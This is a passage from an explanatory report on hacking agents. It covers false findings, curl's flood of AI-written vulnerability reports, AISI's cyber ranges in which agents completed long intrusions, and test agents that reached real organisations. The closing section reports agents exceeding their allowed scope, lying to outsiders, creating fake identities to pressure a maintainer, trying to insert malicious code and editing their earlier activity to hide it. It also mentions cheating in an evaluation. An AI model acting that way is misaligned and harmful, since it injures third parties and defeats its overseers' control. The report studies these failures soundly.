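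In Advani's study, where each method could flag 10% of the customer-service runs for human review, a detector that used simple word statistics and was trained on labelled examples caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's alarms were false, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline runs and used on shop runs, or the reverse. A company would therefore have to train a detector for hacking logs on hacking logs, where the simple features tested in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* barely helped to distinguish supported flags from unsupported ones.

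## Human checking: the curl project and a survey of testers

Validators can't confirm or reject every finding, so people still check many of them by hand. The most detailed public record of this checking comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it has around thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and has blogged about the vulnerability reports it receives. He shares the checking with a security team that had seven members in 2025, most of whom had only a few hours a week for curl.

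### The reports of 2025

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities. It produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). The team confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities in earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) put much of the blame on "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written with AI. In the first half of 2025, the project received about two reports a week. About 20% were slop and about 5% were real vulnerabilities. Removing the obvious slop would have raised the valid rate only to about 6%, so it can't explain the whole decline. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid its use better. He also thought earlier researchers might have already found the easy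 flaws.

Many of these reports came from people using chatbots, not from autonomous agents. The summary of Stenberg's talk *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (2025) describes users who ask a chatbot to find a security problem and then report an answer that sounds right. A chatbot can write such an answer without ever running curl, whereas a hacking agent at least gets replies from its target. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents are right, but it does show what happens when nobody checks a model's claims before reporting them.

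Each report took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. A volunteer with three hours a week for curl could lose all of them to one false finding. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote.

### What a person does to check a finding

The reviewer first tries to reproduce the finding from a clean state, such as a fresh copy of the latest version on a machine not used for earlier attempts. Leftovers can make a false finding look real. For example, if an attack is supposed to create a file, the file may still be there from a previous try. Stenberg advises reporters to include a reproducer, a self-contained script that triggers the problem, because otherwise the team has to write one. He says AI has made this much easier, and reporters can now often get a good reproducer with "a prompt or two".

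The reviewer then has to confirm the effect by looking for a change in the target and checking that the change doesn't occur when the script runs without the attack. XBOW's validators automate much of this for effects that code can measure.

Judging the impact is harder to automate. The reviewer has to decide whether the behaviour is intended and whether an attacker could use it to harm anyone. Stenberg writes that people often report behaviour that curl's documentation already describes or warns against.

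A disputed report about how curl compared a website's name with the name on its security certificate shows how long this can take. The bug was real, and the team fixed it in December 2025, but they decided it was not a vulnerability. It mattered only for names beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, and an attack needed several other unlikely conditions.

The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on disputes over CVE entries. MITRE asked the team three times, in February, May and June 2026, to explain its decision, and then agreed with the team. Reproducing the bug could not have settled the argument, because nobody disputed that the bug existed.

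The reviewer also looks for duplicates by comparing causes as well as titles, since two reports can describe different effects of the same faulty line of code. Nearly a quarter of the XBOW reports that HackerOne's customers had decided on were duplicates. These reports are not false, but recognising each one takes time.

After confirming a vulnerability, the team still has to write a fix, work out which versions contain the flaw and publish an advisory.

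### The cost of one valid finding

Suppose reviewers check $N$ findings, each check takes $t$ hours on average, and a share $v$ of the findings is valid. The checking takes $Nt$ hours and produces $Nv$ valid findings, so

$$\text{checking time per valid finding} = \frac{Nt}{Nv} = \frac{t}{v}$$

At one hour per check, the valid rates from the university network and from curl give these results:

| Source of the findings | Valid rate | Hours per valid finding | Invalid findings per valid one |
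|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 97% | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| ARTEMIS A2 | 82% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| ARTEMIS A1 | 55% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Reports to curl in 2025 | 5% | 20 | 19 |

Raising the share of findings that are valid saves the most checking time when that share is low. If each finding takes an hour to check, going from 5% to 10% saves ten hours per valid finding, while going from 82% to 97% saves about 11 minutes.

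At Stenberg's range of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, curl would have needed 30 to 240 hours of checking for each real vulnerability. At the $60 an hour used earlier for a professional tester, even 30 hours would cost $1,800. The bounty had paid an average of about $1,150 per vulnerability, so checking the reports could easily cost more than the reward.

The formula uses an average, and invalid findings may take less time than valid ones. If a valid finding takes $t_1$ hours to check and an invalid one takes $t_0$, the time per valid finding is

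$$t_1 + t_0\,\frac{1-v}{v}$$

If the team could reject each invalid report in ten minutes, the time spent per valid report, when 5% are valid, would fall from 20 hours to just over four. Most of the damage therefore comes from invalid reports that look plausible, since crude ones can be rejected fairly quickly. In his weekly email of 27 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that some of that week's nine reports had taken a long time to debunk. He added that AI almost always made reports longer than necessary, and recalled one of 736 lines.

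### The end of the bounty and the return of the reports

In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours. Stenberg wrote in an email that week that some described genuine bugs but none was a vulnerability. The project ended its bounty on 31 January. He hoped that no longer paying for reports would remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". He also complained about reporters who argued at length that their findings were critical but did nothing to help fix them.

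Money was probably only part of the problem. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable open-source projects that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg admitted he didn't know why curl was worse affected.

The project also left HackerOne for GitHub's reporting system, but soon regretted it. Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again* that, among other shortcomings, GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. By then the number of reports had dropped substantially.

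The volume of reports soon rose again, but the reports were much better. By April the volume had doubled again and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%, according to a summary of Stenberg (2026), *High-Quality Chaos*. Nearly every report showed signs of AI. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked on social media what curl had done differently.

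Better tools are probably the larger part of the explanation, though the end of the bounty may also have driven away people who were guessing for money. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in an informal poll, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain the trend in those projects.

In posts from autumn 2026, Stenberg writes that fabricated reports are no longer curl's main problem and have been "practically gone" since the spring. The team had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all involving AI. He describes them as typically accurate but far too wordy, and no longer calls them slop.

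### Real flaws that AI tools found

In May 2025, Stenberg said curl had "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help" (post quoted in Willison, 2025). By January 2026, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections (interview excerpted in Tsai, 2026, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*).

Three AI code scanners (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) made the largest early contribution, prompting between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Stenberg thinks a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities.

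In May 2026, Stenberg received a scan made with Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the report, every candidate had gone through a second inspection of the source code. The curl team spent several hours reviewing the five and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg found it "a little amusing" that the AI had declared its own findings confirmed.

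Later scans had similar results:

| Scan | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 documented behaviours |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 | No breakdown |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

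An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. The confirmed count comes from Stenberg's email of 12 June and may have risen later.

The November scan best illustrates the difference between false and overstated findings. Only 11% of its 45 claims were confirmed vulnerabilities, but 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing. At one hour per claim, checking would take nine hours per vulnerability, or just over one hour per real problem. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

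The 11% also partly reflects stricter rules. By November, curl had begun to reject very unlikely problems that it would once have classed as low-severity vulnerabilities, so the share of findings judged valid can fall without the findings getting worse.

In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had already used the same scanner to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the problem, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, but the team still rated the flaw High, the first at that level since 2023, and brought curl's next release forward by two weeks.

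Stenberg thinks the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but he considers AI scanners in general much better than traditional ones at finding security flaws. He warns that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find. He says they can detect when code contradicts its own comments or the rules of a communication protocol. But they have found only new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, and they are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he says human reporters are bad at this too.

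### Why better reports can mean more work

In *The pressure* (2026), written in late May, Stenberg reported that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. The share of valid reports had roughly tripled since 2025, but the team was under more pressure than ever.

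The total checking time is the number of reports multiplied by the time per check, whatever share of the reports is valid. A higher valid rate gives the team more valid findings for the same checking time, but it also adds work, because those findings need repairs and advisories. The table below compares 2025 with spring 2026, assuming one hour to check a report and ten more to deal with a valid one. Both times are invented, and the report numbers are rounded from Stenberg's figures.

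| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Valid rate | 5% | 15% |
| Valid findings per week | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Checking time per valid finding | 20 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Total checking time per week | 3.5 hours | 7 hours |
| Repairs and advisories per week | 1.8 hours | 10.5 hours |
| All work per week | 5.3 hours | 17.5 hours |

The checking time per valid finding falls by two-thirds, but the total work more than triples. This can happen because AI has made reports easy to produce but not as easy to check. On a slide for a talk in February 2026, Stenberg put the cost of asking a model for a security problem at "almost zero".

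Some of the extra work is worth doing. The releases of June, September and October 2026 fixed 49 vulnerabilities in curl, compared with 188 published in the project's history up to early May. The June release alone fixed 18, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). But Stenberg complains that many recent reports depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Publishing a vulnerability also makes work for security teams, who have to update their copies of curl whether or not anyone was at risk.

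The project closed its reporting channels for the whole of July 2026 so the team could rest. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency arose, though he conceded it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. From 26 October, curl required reporters to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them. Stenberg admitted this would not reduce the work per report and would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but he hoped to spread the work among more people.

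### The Pentest-Tools survey

curl is one unusually popular project. For a wider view, the security software company Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 people online on 17 and 18 June 2026 and published the results as *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026). All of them used AI-assisted tools to look for or check vulnerabilities. Only 18% were penetration testers or members of similar attack teams. Others included security engineers (23%) and IT managers (22%).

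Of the 147 respondents who had used AI to generate findings, 87.8% had encountered findings that needed significant manual validation. Of the same 147, 61.2% said that between 5 and 25% of findings needed it, and 26.5% said that more than a quarter did.

A finding that needs validation can still be real. The professionals on the university network also validated their findings by hand, and nearly all were real. A real but complicated flaw may need more validation than an obvious mistake.

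The answers about frustration come closer to measuring errors. When asked for their biggest frustration with AI testing tools, 51 of 156 respondents (33%) named false positives, hallucinated exploits or fabricated findings, the most common answer. However, this category combines invented flaws with ordinary false alarms, which scanners produced long before language models. The answers also don't measure how often these errors occur.

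One respondent described a tool that produced 300 findings, of which 250 were "junk", including duplicates, flaws that nobody could exploit and CVE entries that did not exist. Sorting all 300 took two days. If those were eight-hour days, that is about three minutes per finding, or 19 per useful one. Three minutes is rarely enough to reproduce an attack, so the respondent probably rejected many just from reading them. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* quotes another respondent, a security manager, who complained of "confidence that turns out to be just a big lie".

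Pentest-Tools.com sells testing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Adrian Furtuna, told ITPro that the challenge was to make findings accurate enough to limit manual work, a view that suits the company's business. The survey also excluded people who had tried AI and given up on it, and they might have been more critical.

The survey also provides little evidence about fully autonomous agents. About 74% of respondents used AI for scanning and discovery, but only 37% used it for exploitation and for linking weaknesses into an attack. Many of their complaints are probably about tools that suggest possible flaws and leave the testing to people.

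The survey also asked whether respondents' teams could handle more than 500 AI-generated findings from a single test. 20.3% already had a process for this, while 38.6% said it would strain the team and 29.7% called it unmanageable. At one hour per check, 500 findings would take one person twelve and a half 40-hour weeks.

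## Long intrusions completed without human checking

The curl team checks a tool's claims after the tool has finished, but whether an agent needs a person while it is still working is a separate question. The statement that false claims limit what a hacking agent can do alone could mean any of three things.

People who say a hacking agent needs human oversight could mean that it can't finish an intrusion unless a person corrects it along the way, because it will eventually get stuck on a false belief. They could mean that it can finish, but that nobody should rely on its report without checking it. Or they could mean that a person has to make certain decisions however accurate the agent is, because somebody must answer for breaking into a bank or shutting down a hospital's server.

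The operators of GTG-1002 approved Claude's move to exploitation, but it isn't clear from this whether they wanted to catch mistakes, keep control of whom they attacked, or both. Anthropic's statement that false claims remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks is also ambiguous. It could mean that an agent can't finish an attack alone or that its results need checking. Only the first possibility can be tested simply, by leaving an agent alone with a network and seeing how far it gets.

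### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built such a test, called "The Last Ones". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a simulated company network with about 20 hosts in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move between machines to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

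According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps form nine milestones, which count towards the score as the agent reaches them. The range (the simulated network and its scoring) records progress, so an agent gets no credit just for saying that it has taken over a machine.

The results below come from two AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

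| Model | Published | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

The three finished runs show that an agent can complete a long intrusion without a person correcting it, at least on a network like this one. The agent either corrected any false beliefs it formed in those runs or finished despite them.

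Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs in April are harder to interpret. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. False beliefs may have stopped some of them, but AISI's posts give no count of false claims. In its later post on open-weight models (which anyone can download), AISI cautions that one can't tell from a record of steps whether an agent stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

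Some runs may have ended too soon. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

The rise from three finished runs to six could be chance. If the two versions were equally good, splitting their nine successes at random between two groups of ten runs would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, provides better evidence of improvement. It focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version never finished it, but the later version finished it in three of ten attempts.

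The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. AISI notes that it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. An invented password therefore leads only to a failed login on this range, while on a defended network repeated failures can lock the account and alert the defenders. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

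### Zero Energy, December 2026

AISI then built harder ranges. The Decoder reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In results AISI published on 1 December 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, so success on an undefended network did not reliably predict success on a hardened one.

Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its defences include separate systems for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its designers planted no route to the objective, and AISI told the agents what to obtain but gave them no hints.

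The agents had to obtain the password hash of the administrator account for the research systems. A run counted as solved only if the agent supplied the correct hash, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. This is a good defence against invented credentials because a hash of this type is 32 characters long and looks random. A model can write something that resembles one but has no realistic chance of guessing the right one.

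Two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An agent with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, though 12 straight successes don't prove that an agent never fails.

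GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The time of just over five hours reported in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) was for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. No human helped during these runs, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models could compromise a more secure network "without human help".

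According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", and built or repaired their own tools. Some of those hypotheses were presumably wrong, but a wrong hypothesis does little harm if the next experiment exposes it. An agent can therefore make many mistakes and still work for 15 hours without human correction.

The result has important limits. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

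Most importantly, no person or AI was responding to the attack. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it takes the models' novel behaviour as a sign that they can do more than it has shown. That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, but they might do worse against a defended company, since the lack of defenders and the accidental access made this test easier.

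### How false beliefs accumulate

A simple model shows how an agent can make frequent mistakes and still finish a long attack. Suppose that each step gives the agent a false belief with probability $p$, and that the target immediately exposes a share $c$ of those beliefs, for instance by rejecting a password. The probability that a run of $n$ steps contains no hidden false belief is

$$P = \bigl(1 - p(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

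With 32 steps and a 5% chance of a false belief at each one (an invented figure), the formula gives:

| Share of false beliefs exposed at once | Runs with no hidden false belief |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Half | 44% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 98% |

The agent averages 1.6 mistakes per run in every row, and the difference between 19% and 85% comes entirely from how the target responds to them.

When the target exposes a mistake, the agent loses roughly one step. If the target exposed 90% of mistakes, the agent would repeat about 1.4 steps per run, which adds less than 5% to the work. Invented passwords and the account numbers that AWS refused in November 2025 are mistakes of this kind, because the agent finds out they are wrong when it tries to use them.

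An undetected false belief can spoil every later step that depends on it. If it is equally likely to arise at any of the 32 steps, an average of 15.5 steps follow it. Suppose the agent misreads a reply and wrongly concludes that a file server contains nothing useful. It then has no reason to return to the server, so no error message exposes the mistake. If the only route to the database goes through that server, the agent can spend the rest of its budget searching other machines, and everything it reports about them may be true.

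The formula assumes that false beliefs at different steps are independent and that every step carries the same risk. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. An agent that writes down one wrong conclusion will probably build others on it, and one that misreads a login page may misread the next in the same way, so mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs. For a given average number of mistakes, clustering leaves more runs with none. In the extreme case, 5% of runs would have a false belief at every step and the other 95% would have none, compared with the 19% of clean runs that the formula gives.

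The share of mistakes that the target exposes also varies. It should be close to 100% for passwords on an ordinary server, but it was close to zero for the SQL injection flaw in ATOBench, where the proxy rewrote every reply that would have revealed the flaw. An average of 90% can therefore hide a type of mistake that the agent never discovers, however often it repeats the attack.

In AISI's tests, a 30% completion rate would imply that roughly 3.7% of steps produced a hidden false belief, if such beliefs always ended a run and nothing else did. A 60% rate would imply roughly 1.6%. The true rates of false beliefs that ended runs were probably lower, since runs also fail when the agent lacks skill or runs out of tokens.

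Assuming an equal 3.7% risk of failure at every step predicts less accurately where the runs stopped. Under that assumption, unfinished runs should have completed about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's unfinished runs in April completed about 18. This suggests that a few difficult steps late in the attack caused many of the failures, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy would be surprising for an agent that couldn't correct itself. Either it formed very few false beliefs in 15 hours of work, or it discovered nearly all the ones that mattered. The success rate alone fits both explanations, but AISI's description of hypotheses and experiments favours the second.

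### Finishing the attack and trusting the report

AISI could recognise success on Zero Energy because it knew the correct hash. Someone using an agent usually has no correct answer to compare against, and how much they need to check depends on what they wanted the agent to do.

A criminal who wants control of a network can log in to check whether the agent succeeded. A spy can't as easily confirm that a stolen document is secret, which was part of GTG-1002's problem. A company that pays for a penetration test wants to know about every weakness the agent found, not just the one that led to the administrator's account. An agent that reached that account would get full marks under AISI's scoring even if the rest of its report were filled with false findings.

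Where success is easy to confirm, an unreliable agent can make up for its failures by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of finishing, at least one of five will finish 83% of the time:

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Such attempts are cheap. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. None of these models finishes as often as 30% of the time, but five runs at $85 would cost only $425. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder, so the attempts would no longer be independent.

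AISI's staff read transcripts for signs of cheating before publishing results, even when scoring is automatic. AISI says this extra work slows the production of reliable results, and that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. An agent can complete an attack without human help, but people still have to check its results afterwards, which limits how quickly anyone can safely use them.

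### Agents that attacked real targets during tests

An agent's accuracy also does not determine who may decide what it attacks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents under test entered the systems of real organisations in 2026.

Anthropic found four incidents, all in hacking evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To look for similar cases, Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

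In Anthropic's account, the agent's false belief came from the people who set up the test, not from a made-up password or a misread reply. Real servers respond much as simulated ones do, so an agent may get little evidence that what it was told is wrong. It could report every vulnerability and password correctly and still be attacking somebody who had never agreed to take part. Checking its findings against the target would confirm them without revealing that mistake.

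AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident of AISI's own in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

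In AISI's account, the agent lied to outsiders to get its code accepted, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI does not describe it as inventing vulnerabilities or falsely telling the evaluators that it had broken in.

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. This explains only some of the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

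A person who approved the targets, or software that blocked all others, would have helped prevent this. Better hacking skill would not have prevented it and might have made it worse, because a more accurate agent would have wasted less time on failed attempts against people it had no right to attack. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. It also requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
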